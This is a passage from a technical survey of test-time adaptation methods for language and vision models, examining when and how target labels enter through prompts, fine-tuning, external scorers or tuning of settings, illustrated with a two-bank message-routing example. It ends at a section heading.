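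A user without the training images can't measure that distance. Press and colleagues instead estimate accuracy from how many predictions change during adaptation, with an average error of 5.75 points across 23 datasets. The two-bank argument still applies, because they calibrated the estimate on datasets with known labels and it would give the same figure for both banks.

### What prior knowledge and a routing policy add

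A language model may have learned from its training text about banks that "pending" usually describes a card payment. If 70% of banks send such messages to the card team, and the banks are of equal size, always choosing that team will be right for 70% of the messages on average, compared with 50% if the two practices were equally common. But this knowledge is the same at Bank A and Bank B, so the model still sends the messages to the same team at both and is wrong at one of them.

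Prior knowledge is more useful when the messages contain a clue. If a customer writes, "Your transfers team says my payment is pending," a model that understands the sentence can use the clue without a labelled example. But the two banks' messages are then no longer identical, so the argument doesn't apply. In the tables studied by Zeng and colleagues, a language model's general knowledge helped inconsistently without fine-tuning on target labels.

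A written routing policy can resolve the ambiguity. If pending payments go to the card team under Bank A's policy and to the transfers team under Bank B's, the procedure has different information at each bank and can be right at both. This doesn't refute the argument either, because the argument covers only procedures that have nothing but the messages. Although nobody has labelled an individual message, one line of policy supplies the answer for a fifth of them, so the method's access assumptions should list the policy as outside knowledge.

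The policy has to be specific enough to determine the best action. Jhawar and Wang prove that evidence does this exactly when all the targets consistent with it share a best action. "Send payment queries to the responsible team" is consistent with both banks' practices, so a procedure given only this sentence and the messages would still average at most 86%.

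## When may a method use labelled target examples?

The bank's 32 filed messages are labelled target examples, so a method that uses them falls outside the strict definitions. Several groups of researchers allow such labels anyway and call the result test-time adaptation or test-time training. They keep the query's own label hidden until the system has answered. They give different reasons for allowing the other labels, and the reason affects how many labels a method may use and when.

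### When the shift calls for labels

Zeng and colleagues base their case for using labelled target examples on the kind of shift involved. People in different places mostly agree on what a photograph shows, so shifts in image recognition usually come from changes in the inputs. In the tables they study, which describe people in different states, the correct answers often change, so Zeng and colleagues look for models that a few target labels can correct.

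Their pipeline has four steps.

1. A program writes each row of the table as text, in the form "The [feature name] is [value]", and adds a description of the task.
2. A language model, e5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, converts the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The researchers train a small neural network to predict the answer from the embedding, using 20,000 labelled people from the source state.
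4. They train that network a little further on 32 labelled people from the target state. (Another 32 go towards choosing settings.)

They tried this with 22 algorithms on three questions: whether someone earns over $50,000, whether a young adult still lives at last year's address, and whether a person on a low income has public health insurance. Each question has 2,550 pairs of source and target states, for a total of 7,650. They estimated that most of the drop in performance came from changed answers rather than changed inputs.

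On the insurance question, the 32 labels raised average macro F1 (which gives both possible answers equal weight) by 1.2 points over all 2,550 pairs and by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the strongest conditional shift. The other 2,050 pairs therefore gained only about 0.2 points on average, so the labels helped mainly where the theory predicts they should. This is less useful for deciding whether to pay for labels, because measuring the severity of a conditional shift also requires target labels.

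The effect varied by question. Among the pairs with a clear winner, the share their network won rose from 45% to 56% on insurance and from 78% to 86% on addresses, but only from 85% to 86% on income. The effect also depended on how the method used the labels. In one variant, the researchers wrote out the data on the 32 labelled people as text and gave the network an embedding of that text as background, with no further training. This variant roughly matched fine-tuning on income but did worse than it on the other two questions, and on addresses it did worse than no adaptation.

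For an explanation, Zeng and colleagues turn to a known bound on the target error of a model trained on a mixture of source and target examples. One of its terms is

$$2(1-\alpha)\,\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_h\big[\epsilon_P(h)+\epsilon_Q(h)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight given to target examples, and $\epsilon_P(h)$ and $\epsilon_Q(h)$ are the errors of a model $h$ on the source and target. Suppose the retailers and the bank file the same messages differently, and these make up a fifth of the traffic in both places. Any single model gets each such message wrong in one place or the other, so $\lambda$ is at least 0.2. The term vanishes only as $\alpha$ approaches one, when the model relies on target labels alone. But with 32 target labels against 20,000 source labels, the researchers themselves expect $\alpha$ to be close to zero. The bound explains why conditional shift is hard,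 but not why so few labels helped.

### Labels in the prompt

Upasani and colleagues treat worked examples in the prompt as an update to the model's behaviour, and more examples as a larger update. They don't argue that labels are necessary. Their main test uses Banking77, a set of customers' messages to a bank, sorted into 77 categories.

The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose with the number of examples and appeared to level off at 50 to 70 per heading, or 3,850 to 5,390 in a single prompt. The evidence for a plateau is limited because 5,390 examples filled the model's context, so the experiment had to stop there. With examples drawn at random from the whole dataset, accuracy was still rising slightly, from 80.8% at 50 per heading to 82.3% at 70.

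Accuracy also varied by 2–3% across ten shuffles, which the paper attributes to the order of the examples. According to its appendix, the repeated runs also varied the choice of examples, so order may not be the only cause.

The choice of examples made a larger difference. When the prompt contained only the most similar example under each heading, 77 in all, accuracy was 83.4%, slightly better than with 5,390 random ones. With 70 similar examples per heading, accuracy fell to 67.4%. However, a program can pick the most similar examples only from a larger labelled collection. A bank with only 77 filed messages could not copy this result because it would have nothing to choose from. A method's access assumptions should therefore include all the labels it can draw on, not only those in the prompt.

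Examples helped little with translation. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 32 examples raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 34.5 to 37.5 for English to German and from 44.8 to 47.0 for German to English. But four examples raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 38.8% to 93.7%. They probably showed the model how to write its answers so that the scoring program would accept them, since four questions are too few to have taught it that much science.

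Upasani and colleagues' experiments probably do not test distribution shift. They draw the Banking77 examples and the queries from the same dataset, so there is no deliberate shift between them. Any shift would be between Llama's training text and Banking77, which they do not measure. Their definition of test-time adaptation doesn't mention shift either. A proper test might give the model labelled messages from retailers in one run and the same number from the target bank in another. Any improvement common to both runs would come from learning the task in general, and only the difference between them would show adaptation to the bank.

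The experiments show that labels can teach a model a filing scheme, which the bank needs if its headings mean something different there. But the experiments would look the same if the model had never been trained for any other domain.

### Training on a puzzle's own examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle has two to seven worked pairs of grids, in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must apply that rule to a new grid. Since the rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, practice on other puzzles may not help much. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a distribution shift within each puzzle, between the worked pairs and the new grid.

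Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, trained a model on each puzzle's worked pairs just before the model answered that puzzle.

1. A program hides the output of C, and the model practises predicting it from A, B and the input of C. Doing the same for A and B gives three practice puzzles.
2. The two remaining pairs can come in either order, which makes six practice puzzles. Rotating and reflecting the grids gives eight versions of each, or 48, and swapping colours gives more. The researchers use at most 250.
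3. The model trains on these through a temporary low-rank correction (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone.
4. It then attempts the real puzzle in several rotated and reflected versions. The program turns the answers back and takes a vote.
5. The next puzzle starts from the original model, with a new correction.

This procedure raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%, with two guesses allowed. The researchers had already tuned the model on synthetic puzzles. When they applied the procedure to another team's model, accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 39.3% under that team's own version of test-time training.

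The model that scored 18.3% also had the worked pairs in its prompt, so both sides of the comparison had the same labels. The gain comes from training on the pairs and from the vote. In tests with a smaller model on 80 puzzles, training on each pair separately, instead of building practice puzzles from the pairs, cut the number solved by 38%. Leaving out the rotations and other transformations cut it by 55%.

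Akyürek and colleagues also tested the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks in ordinary language, with ten worked examples per task. Training on the examples as well as including them in the prompt raised accuracy from 50.5%, with the prompt alone, to 57.8%. The benefit varied by task, and accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4% on judging whether a logical expression is true or false.

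Later work on ARC used the same labels in other ways. Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025), in *Product of Experts with LLMs*, kept the training on worked pairs and added a systematic search for likely answers, reaching 71.6% on the public puzzles. Land's system updates no weights. Several strong models propose answers from text, images and code, and other models judge those answers. The system scored 94.5% on a non-public set of the original kind of puzzle and 72.9% on a harder second edition. Training on the pairs is therefore no longer necessary for a high score, but Land's scores don't show that it is useless, because they come from different puzzles and much stronger models.

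### Choosing which layers to run

A language model normally passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers, each once. Štefánik, Kadlčík and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Routing as a New Dimension for Test-Time Versatility of LLMs*, keep the weights but change the sequence, by skipping some layers or running a short block again. They choose the sequence with the help of $n$ worked examples. The model takes each example in turn as the question, with the others in its prompt, and $q_i$ is the probability that it gives to the correct answer of example $i$. The score of a sequence is the average,

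$$\frac{q_1+q_2+\dots+q_n}{n}.$$

Suppose the usual sequence of layers assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the correct answers for three labelled examples. Its score is the average, 0.33. A sequence that repeats layers five to seven and assigns 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.50, so the procedure ranks it higher.

They tested this on 177 ARC puzzles in a multiple-choice version, which is easier than drawing the grid. A seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 27.1% with its usual sequence, 42.9% with the chosen sequence, and 54.0% with a vote over fifteen sequences chosen using different subsets of the examples. The paper says two or three examples double the model's accuracy, but this is true only of the vote. For the stronger Qwen3-8B, the chosen sequence lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 69.9%.

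Štefánik and colleagues call the method training-free, and it computes no gradients. But it still needs labels, because its score depends on the correct answers, as a training loss would.

### Are the worked examples part of the question?

Franzen and colleagues write an ARC puzzle as

$$p=\big((x_i,y_i)_{i=1}^{k},\,\hat x\big),$$

meaning $k$ worked pairs together with a new input $\hat x$. Seen this way, the outputs $y_i$ are part of the question. The only label is the answer for $\hat x$, and nobody reveals that, so a method could train on the pairs and still claim to have used no labels beyond its input.

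This argument is persuasive for ARC. Without the worked pairs, a solver would have only a coloured grid and no indication of what to do with it. Akyürek and colleagues give the score without them as zero. Every person or program that attempts the puzzle receives the pairs, and nobody has to label anything extra after the model is deployed.

The argument is much weaker for BIG-Bench Hard. Each task comes with written instructions, and the same paper reports 40.9% accuracy without worked examples, so the questions make sense without them. The researchers drew ten labelled items at random from each task's dataset and tested on the rest, so they chose to supply labels for other target items. The same goes for Banking77.

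A bank customer's message also arrives alone. A member of staff supplies the 32 filed messages, and pasting them in front of the customer's message does not make them part of what the customer asked. If anything in a prompt counted as input, the bank could paste in thousands of filed messages and still say that it had used no target labels, so the term would exclude nothing.

If the question would still make sense without the examples, they count as extra information that somebody had to provide. Calling them input also doesn't answer the argument about two banks with identical messages, because the banks' worked examples would differ.

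Both papers state that they assume access to labelled examples. Akyürek and colleagues say that earlier test-time training used only the input and that they extend it to worked examples. Štefánik and colleagues say that their method, like every few-shot method, assumes that examples of the query's own task are available.

### Buying labels during use

A system can also obtain labels after it has answered. In *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, Gui, Li and Ji (2024) propose combining fully test-time adaptation with active learning, in which a procedure chooses the items that people should label. They argue that most methods without labels can handle only minor shifts, and prove that a limited number of labelled test items improves performance across test domains.

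In *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models*, Bang, Ahn and colleagues (2026) require the model to answer item $t$ before it may request that item's label. The label counts against a fixed budget and arrives after a delay of at least one item, so it can help only with later items. They call such labels "future-only". The model therefore cannot inflate its score on a difficult item by requesting the label, because only its first answer counts.

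ACTOR works with models that match images to text, and doesn't change their weights. It keeps the model's answer if the model is confident. If the model is uncertain, ACTOR finds the two labelled images most similar to the new one. When both have the same label, such as "tulip", and are similar enough to the new image, that label becomes the answer. Otherwise, ACTOR keeps the model's answer and requests a label for future use.

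The fairest way to measure how much the labels help is to compare the same method with and without them. On ten datasets covering different subjects, adding ACTOR to a label-free method called TDA raised average accuracy from 68.1% to 72.7%. On ImageNet and four shifted versions of it, the average rose only from 65.2% to 66.4%. Bang and colleagues also gave the labels to two methods that train the model's text prompt by gradient descent. ACTOR beat them by about 2.5 points, so some of its benefit comes from how it reuses the labels.

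The default labelling budget in their experiments is 10% of the images. The same share of the bank's 2,000 messages would be 200 labels, far more than the 32 it has.

*WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) uses one label each for at most half of the batches of test images, whereas earlier active methods for image classifiers used one to three labels for every batch. With the usual batch size of 64, that is under 1% of the images, which would be about 16 of the bank's messages. On ImageNet-K, a set of images with a natural shift, its average error was 57.2%, compared with 58.0% to 59.2% for four earlier methods.

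The method requests a label when the model is confident about an unusually large share of the batch, on the expectation that a correction helps more when adaptation is going well. Within the batch, it picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a running average of the model's recent versions. Most active learning methods, including ACTOR, instead request labels for the examples the model is least sure about.

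### Being told only right or wrong

Annotators may not have time to give full labels. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, ask them only whether the model's answer is correct. They cite an earlier study in which choosing among 50 classes took 11.7 seconds on average, with a 12.7% error rate, while a yes-or-no comparison took 1.6 seconds with a 0.8% error rate.

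At those speeds, an annotator could give 234 yes-or-no answers in the time needed for 32 full labels. If the model were right 60% of the time, the annotator would confirm about 140 correct labels and rule out one wrong answer on each of the other 94 examples. The advantage would be smaller at the bank, because choosing among five headings is faster than choosing among 50. Confirming an answer provides as much information as a full label, but rejecting one provides much less unless there are only two possible answers.

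Their method, BiTTA, rewards confirmed predictions and penalises rejected ones. It also rewards unlabelled predictions that stay the same when the program randomly switches off parts of the network. Its accuracy was on average 13.3 points higher than that of the other methods they tested, and it also beat an active method that received full labels. A yes or no can't be more informative than a full label, but the two methods learn in different ways, and BiTTA evidently makes better use of the feedback it receives.

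*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) puts this kind of feedback in a language model's prompt. The setting is close to the bank's, though the paper doesn't call it test-time adaptation. The model classifies a Banking77 message and is told whether it was right, and later prompts may include the episode. Over a stream of 10,000 messages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on separate test messages rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

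The paper describes this as learning "without access to gold labels", and the model never sees a correct heading that it hasn't proposed itself. But the best version discards every episode in which the model was wrong, so it keeps only messages with their correct headings. This is the same kind of content that Upasani and colleagues put in their prompts, except that here the model had to guess each heading first. When the researchers removed or reversed the feedback, the model learned almost nothing, so seeing messages from the domain did not by itself account for the gain.

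Keeping the wrong guesses in the prompt mostly prevented the models from learning. Knowing that an answer is "not deliveries" is useful in principle, but these models made poor use of it.

Monea and colleagues also replaced the headings with arbitrary names such as "label5", so that the models couldn't use general knowledge to work out what they meant. This is similar to the case of a bank whose filing scheme exists nowhere else. Learning from feedback alone still worked to some extent, but less well. When the prompt began with one correct example per heading, the models were almost as accurate as with a prompt full of correct examples.

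### The same system with and without answers

Most of these studies compare different methods, which makes it hard to isolate the value of labels. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, tested one system, ACE, with and without labels. ACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and builds a set of written notes for the prompt. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second looks for lessons in the attempt, and a third adds them to the notes. The second copy sees the correct answer only in the runs with labels.

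The table gives results in percent for the model DeepSeek-V3.1. In FiNER, the model tags items in financial reports with one of 139 types, and in Formula it does financial calculations. In AppWorld, an agent completes tasks by writing code to operate apps such as email, and the AppWorld column averages four completion rates.

| Run | FiNER | Formula | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 70.7 | 67.5 | 42.4 |
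| Offline, with answers | 78.3 | 85.5 | 59.4 |
| Offline, without answers | 71.1 | 83.0 | 57.2 |
| Online, with answers | 76.7 | 76.5 | not reported |
| Online, without answers | 67.3 | 78.5 | 56.1 |

In the offline runs, ACE learns from the correct answers in a separate training portion of each dataset before the test begins. In the online runs, it answers each test item and then learns from that item's correct answer.

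On FiNER, access to the answers added 7.2 points offline and 9.4 online, and without them online adaptation did worse than no adaptation. On Formula, the answers added 2.5 points offline, but online the run without them did slightly better. On AppWorld, they added 2.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of feedback other than labels. In AppWorld, code either runs or fails, and the agent can learn from the result. FiNER has no such signal, and its 139 types are conventions, like a bank's headings. Formula is harder to explain this way because the model gained a great deal there without seeing answers. Perhaps the model can check its own calculations more easily than its own tags.

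The fall on FiNER was specific to DeepSeek. In the paper's appendix, three other models gained 1.1 to 3.9 points in the same online run without answers. Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier note-taking system, scored 2.4 to 10.8 points below no adaptation on FiNER for all four models when it had no answers, but gained 3.5 points on DeepSeek when it had them.

Two of the paper's summary figures are easy to misread. The paper reports 59.5% for online adaptation on AppWorld, but a later table shows that this run began with notes from an earlier offline stage, and that the system reached 56.1% without them. The reported 10.6% gain on agent tasks is relative to other adaptation methods, not the unadapted model. It also averages ACE's offline scores obtained with and without answers, so it doesn't measure adaptation under either rule.

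## What does it mean to hide target labels from the base model?

ACE, the note-taking system, learned from correct answers without changing the weights of the model doing the tasks. *MedAdapter* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines test-time adaptation around a similar arrangement. Its method trains on labelled examples from the target domain. The definition requires only "target domain label information to remain invisible to the original LLM", so a second, much smaller model may use the labels freely.

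They describe this in a footnote as a "slightly different" definition from those in several existing studies, but the difference is more than slight. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026), for example, adaptation uses unlabelled test samples and never has access to their labels, with no exception for a second model.

### Four meanings of "hidden"

Suppose the bank now uses a large language model that it can reach only over the internet, and says that it hid its 32 filed messages from this model. That could mean any of four things:

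1. The labels never update the model's weights.
2. The labels never appear in the model's prompt. Many-shot prompting breaks this rule, although it leaves the weights alone.
3. The labels never train a component that reads or corrects the model's outputs. Zeng and colleagues break this rule when they train a small network on a frozen language model's embeddings.
4. The labels never guide the choice of settings, such as how many answers to request for each message.

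The bank could obey the rule about weights and break the other three. It might paste eight filed messages into the prompt, train a small scorer on another sixteen to choose among the model's answers, and use the last eight to decide how many answers to request. All 32 labels would then affect the results, even though the base model's weights had not changed.

Shi and colleagues' definition keeps labels out of the weights and the prompt. It deliberately lets them train the component that corrects the outputs.

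### Mixing in stored text

An early design of this kind needs no second language model. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-Adapter*, start from an existing method that looks up similar passages. A program goes through text from the target domain and, at each position, stores a vector that represents the preceding words, along with the token that came next. To predict a new token, it finds the 1,024 stored contexts nearest to the current one and turns their next tokens into a probability distribution, $p_{\text{kNN}}$, in which nearer contexts count for more. It then mixes this with the language model's own prediction:

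$$p(y\mid x)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x).$$

Suppose the bank stores its filed messages, each followed by its heading, and a customer writes "I want to cancel my order". The right heading at this bank is "payments", but the model gives it a probability of 0.3 and gives "cancellations" 0.6. The probabilities from the stored messages are 0.9 for payments and 0.1 for cancellations. With a weight of $\lambda=0.4$ on the stored messages, payments gets $0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.3=0.54$ and cancellations gets 0.40, so the system answers correctly. With $\lambda=0.25$, payments gets 0.45 and cancellations gets 0.475, so the answer is still wrong.

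So the choice of $\lambda$ matters, and choosing it well requires target data. Huang and colleagues learn a separate $\lambda$ for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, using held-out text from the target domain. The method requires access to the model's embeddings and next-token probabilities, but not its weights.

They tested the adapter on GPT-2, a small model with public weights, to compare it with fine-tuning. On a collection of novels, perplexity was 20.2 for the model alone, 12.5 with stored text and a fixed $\lambda$, and 10.4 with the learned values. The adapter matched or beat fine-tuning with fewer than ten thousand training tokens, but fine-tuning did better with more than a million.

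Much of the gain did not depend on the target domain. When the store held Wikipedia articles instead of novels, the fixed mixture still reached 14.0 on the novels.

### When plain text counts as labels

Huang and colleagues store text without headings or other task labels, but they describe each stored token as the "ground-truth next token" for its context. Whether that token counts as a label depends on what the system is scored on. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, so any text from the target domain is a set of labelled target examples for that score. The same text is usually unlabelled for the task of filing messages. The bank's 2,000 unfiled messages, for example, have a next-token target at nearly every position but no headings.

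Sun, Chen and colleagues can therefore fairly call training on retrieved passages "fully unsupervised" for question answering, where the score depends on an answer that nobody has labelled. But text can contain task answers by accident. If the bank's archive includes replies such as "We have passed your pending payment to the transfers team", a model that learns to predict those replies is learning how the bank routes messages.

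### A small tuned model beside a large one

*CombLM* (Ormazabal, Artetxe and Agirre, 2023) uses a small language model trained on target text instead of Huang and colleagues' store. It mixes this model's predictions with those of a large frozen model, using the same kind of formula. In one version, a small network sets $\lambda$ at each position from the entropies of the two predictions, so the mixture can favour whichever model is more certain. Fitting this network took 1,000 passages of target text. The method needs full output probabilities from both models, and both must divide text into the same tokens.

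The large model had 30 billion parameters and the small one 1.3 billion. On Amazon reviews, perplexity was 20.4 for the large model, 17.0 for the small one after training, and 15.5 for the two together. The trained small model alone beat the large one on all three datasets, and combining them lowered perplexity by a further 9% on Amazon reviews, 4% on court opinions and 2% on company emails. On the emails, the trained small model cut perplexity from 5.53 to 3.30, and adding the large model lowered it only to 3.24, so describing that result as "adapting" the large model overstates it.

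The combination helped more on translation, where its average quality score was 56.8, compared with 53.6 for the better single model. For this task, the small model trained on about 2.5 million translated sentence pairs, which are task labels in the ordinary sense.

As a control, Ormazabal and colleagues combined the large model with an untrained copy of the small one. Perplexity on the reviews stayed at 20.4, which shows that the small model's training mattered, not just its presence.

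Later work has tried to reduce the number of API calls that such combinations need. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) fits a statistical stand-in for the large model on a small dataset, then queries the large model only where the stand-in's predictions are uncertain.

### Scoring whole answers

Some services return only text. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *BBox-Adapter*, call a model behind such a service a black box, and one that also reveals its output probabilities a grey box. The two methods above need at least a grey box. For black boxes, they train a scorer of 0.1 to 0.3 billion parameters, which gives a number $g(x,y)$ to each answer $y$ to a question $x$. Training pushes the scores of target answers above those of answers that the system generated. The intended result is

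$$p_{\text{adapted}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)\,e^{g(x,y)}.$$

If the model is twice as likely to write answer A as answer B, but B's score is 1 higher, B becomes the more likely answer because $e\approx2.7$ is more than 2.

The system approximates this one sentence at a time. The model writes several possible next sentences, the scorer keeps the three best partial answers, and the model continues from those. The scorer doesn't need labels in the prompt, although the researchers put two worked examples there in some tests. Even without those examples, the labels used to train the scorer affect which text the model continues from, so the distinction between hiding labels from the prompt and hiding them from the surrounding components is less sharp than it looks.

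The table gives GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy in percent. For TruthfulQA, this is the share of answers that were both true and informative. The third row uses preferred answers picked by GPT-4, a stronger model, instead of true labels.

| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.6 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
| Scorer, true answers | 71.6 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 78.5 |
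| Scorer, GPT-4's choices | 69.9 | 73.5 | 82.1 | 78.3 |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | 76.9 | 69.9 | 95.0 | 79.0 |

GPT-4's choices worked about as well as true answers, so the design doesn't depend on target labels. Using GPT-4 instead makes it depend on outside knowledge from a stronger model. An untrained scorer did worse than no adaptation on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several unstated reasoning steps, so extra candidate answers alone don't explain the gain there.

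Shi and colleagues use a simpler version. The model writes eight complete answers to each training question, a program marks each one right or wrong, and a scorer with 110 million parameters learns to predict the mark. For a new question, the scorer picks one of the model's answers.

In their results, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy over eight medical datasets averages 56.5% without adaptation, 62.4% with a majority vote among its own answers, and 66.2% with the scorer. The vote uses no labels and accounts for about three-fifths of the improvement, which suggests that the labels added the other two-fifths.

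A scorer also can't choose an answer that the model never writes. If the bank's model always files "I want to cancel my order" under cancellations, the scorer can't move it to payments. This may partly explain why fine-tuning reached 91.3% and the scorer only 75.1% on one of the eight datasets, which tests whether one medical statement follows from another.

### Reweighting output probabilities

Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, go back to grey-box access and multiply probabilities where the earlier methods average them. Let $b$ be the base model's probabilities for the next token and $r$ those of a small reweighting model. Their method, Plugin, uses

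$$p=\frac{b\odot r}{\lVert b\odot r\rVert_1},$$

which means multiplying the two probabilities for each token and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose $b$ gives cancellations 0.6, payments 0.3 and everything else 0.1, while $r$ gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Treating "everything else" as a single token, the products are 0.12, 0.21 and 0.01, which rescale to 35%, 62% and 3%. Multiplication is less able than averaging to introduce an answer that the base model considers almost impossible, because a number close to zero usually stays close to zero.

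During training, the base model stays frozen and the loss compares the two models' combined prediction with the correct token, so the small model learns to correct the base model. Hiranandani and colleagues trained the small model on the small validation portion of each dataset, setting aside 40% of that portion for choosing settings. They therefore used labels in two of the four routes, training and choosing settings.

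The benefit varied widely by task. Plugin raised Llama-3.1-8B's ROUGE-L score (a measure of overlap with a reference text) from 24.9 to 50.4 on CommonGen, where the model writes a sentence containing given words. Putting three worked examples in the prompt raised it only to 31.2. On restaurant descriptions, Plugin raised the score from 50.0 to 52.5, and three examples raised it to 51.3. But Plugin had far more than three labels, so these comparisons don't show that reweighting uses labels better than a long prompt would. On Adidas product descriptions, Plugin scored 17.6 and a small model trained alone scored 17.5.

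In one experiment, the researchers deliberately created a shift by fine-tuning the base model on descriptions of infrastructure, then training Plugin on descriptions of people. The share of generated sentences about people rose from 18% to 71%.

The papers disagree about how often users of closed models can get the necessary probabilities. Hiranandani and colleagues say that many commercial models don't currently provide them, and urge providers to do so. *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (2025) lists GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 among closed models that still provide them. Part of the disagreement may be over how much counts as access, since Huang and colleagues noted in 2023 that one service returned probabilities for at most five tokens.

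In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) reduce the correction to a single fixed list of numbers, one per token. Many services let users add such a list to the model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities. The researchers learn the list from the model's token probabilities and from sampled answers that a program has checked against the correct ones.

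Adding $\delta$ to the logit of "payments", with the others unchanged, multiplies the odds of that heading by $e^\delta$ for every message. The correction for label shift has this form, so it could help if payments were simply more common at the bank. But it can't move "I want to cancel my order" to payments without also pushing genuine cancellations toward that heading.

The gains were small. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 22.2% to 28.9% on GPQA, or three more correct answers out of 45. According to Cohen and colleagues, the list mostly captured formatting and when to stop, and they found that LoRA fine-tuning worked better.

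### Why keep the labels outside?

The simplest reason to hide target labels from the base model is that users of a closed model can't change its weights. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, but Sun, Zhuang and colleagues object that providers reveal little about what they train, and that the service costs more than their own method, which trains a scorer instead. For StrategyQA, they paid $153 to fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo and $3.48 to train the scorer. The saving is smaller when the models answer questions, because the scorer needs many candidate sentences. A thousand questions cost $5.37 with the scorer, $7.50 with the fine-tuned model and $0.41 with neither.

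Privacy is the other main reason, especially in medicine, where uploading patients' records for fine-tuning may break the law. But hiding labels from a model's weights does not guarantee that they are hidden from the company that runs it. Shi and colleagues' scorer trains locally after the model has answered every training question, so the provider of a closed model receives the questions but not the labels. Under *kNN-Adapter*, a provider that computed the embeddings would receive all the stored text, including the next tokens. *CombLM* would send much less, since the large model processes only the queries and the passages used for fitting.

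A frozen base model also makes experiments easier to interpret, because any improvement must come from what the researchers added. That could be labels, extra samples or a second pretrained model with knowledge of its own. Comparisons such as the majority vote in Shi and colleagues' results and the untrained small model in *CombLM* can separate their effects.

### Adapting the model or adapting the system

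One objection is that the system as a whole has still learned from target labels. The two banks receive identical messages but route pending payments to different teams. If each trains a scorer on its own 32 filed messages, the same frozen model can be part of two systems that each route those payments correctly for their bank. Unlabelled messages could not produce this difference, because they are the same at both banks.

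There is also a short mathematical version. For any fine-tuned model $p_{\text{FT}}$, let $g=\log(p_{\text{FT}}/p_{\text{LM}})$. Then

$$p_{\text{FT}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{LM}}(y\mid x)\,e^{g(x,y)},$$

which is the form of Sun, Zhuang and colleagues' adapted system. In principle, then, a correction applied outside the model can change its answers in every way that fine-tuning can. Real scorers fall short of this because they are small and see only a few candidates, not because the labels are hidden from the weights.

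In *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to imitate fine-tuning in this way to match an individual author's style. For each token in the author's past writing, a program measures the gap between the model's prediction and the token the author used. It then estimates how training on those gaps would have changed the logits for the current prompt, and adds that change to them directly. The estimate comes from running the model ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off, which requires more control over the model than most text services offer.

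On three writing tasks with Qwen3-8B, this method had an average ROUGE-1 score of 0.335, compared with 0.321 for fine-tuning and 0.271 for prompting with five of the author's texts. For one randomly chosen author, the researchers compared one step of their method with one step of fine-tuning. On the ten tokens that their method raised most, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.875, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.601 on the top fifty tokens, so the method only partly imitates fine-tuning. But if a method can match fine-tuning's scores without changing any weights, we can infer very little about supervision from fixed weights.

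"Hidden from the base model" seems best read as a description of access to the model, which is useful for a bank that can't change the model it rents. It doesn't mean that the method uses no labels. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods by whether they change the agent, meaning the central model, or the tools around it, such as retrievers, memory and smaller models. It separately classifies them by where the training signal comes from.

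A frozen model can be adapted with or without true labels. *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) pairs a small local model with a closed one, much as *CombLM* does, but trains the small model without true labels. *TTHE* also hides the labels from every part of the system, and uses one frozen model to solve tasks, propose changes to the surrounding program and judge those changes. Its accuracy on a set of database questions rose from 12.7% to 48.7%, compared with 16.0% for a vote over ten runs of the original program.

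The boundary between model and system is partly a matter of convention. Jiang and colleagues count a refined prompt as a change to the agent, but they usually count an external memory as a tool, even though retrieved content often reaches the model through its prompt. Having a clerk paste the bank's 32 filed messages into the prompt would probably count as adapting the agent, while having a memory program learn which of them to retrieve would count as adapting a tool, even though the model might receive exactly the same text.

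## How do target labels enter through tuning and scoring?

A method that keeps target labels out of its weights, prompt and surrounding components can still depend on them if they are used to choose its settings. Tent's loss contains no labels, but its user must pick a learning rate, batch size, number of steps and stopping point. If researchers try several values and report the ones that score best on the labelled test set, they have used target labels, a practice called oracle selection. The bank could not do this with its 2,000 unfiled messages because they have no labels to score against.

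### Choosing settings with and without the answers

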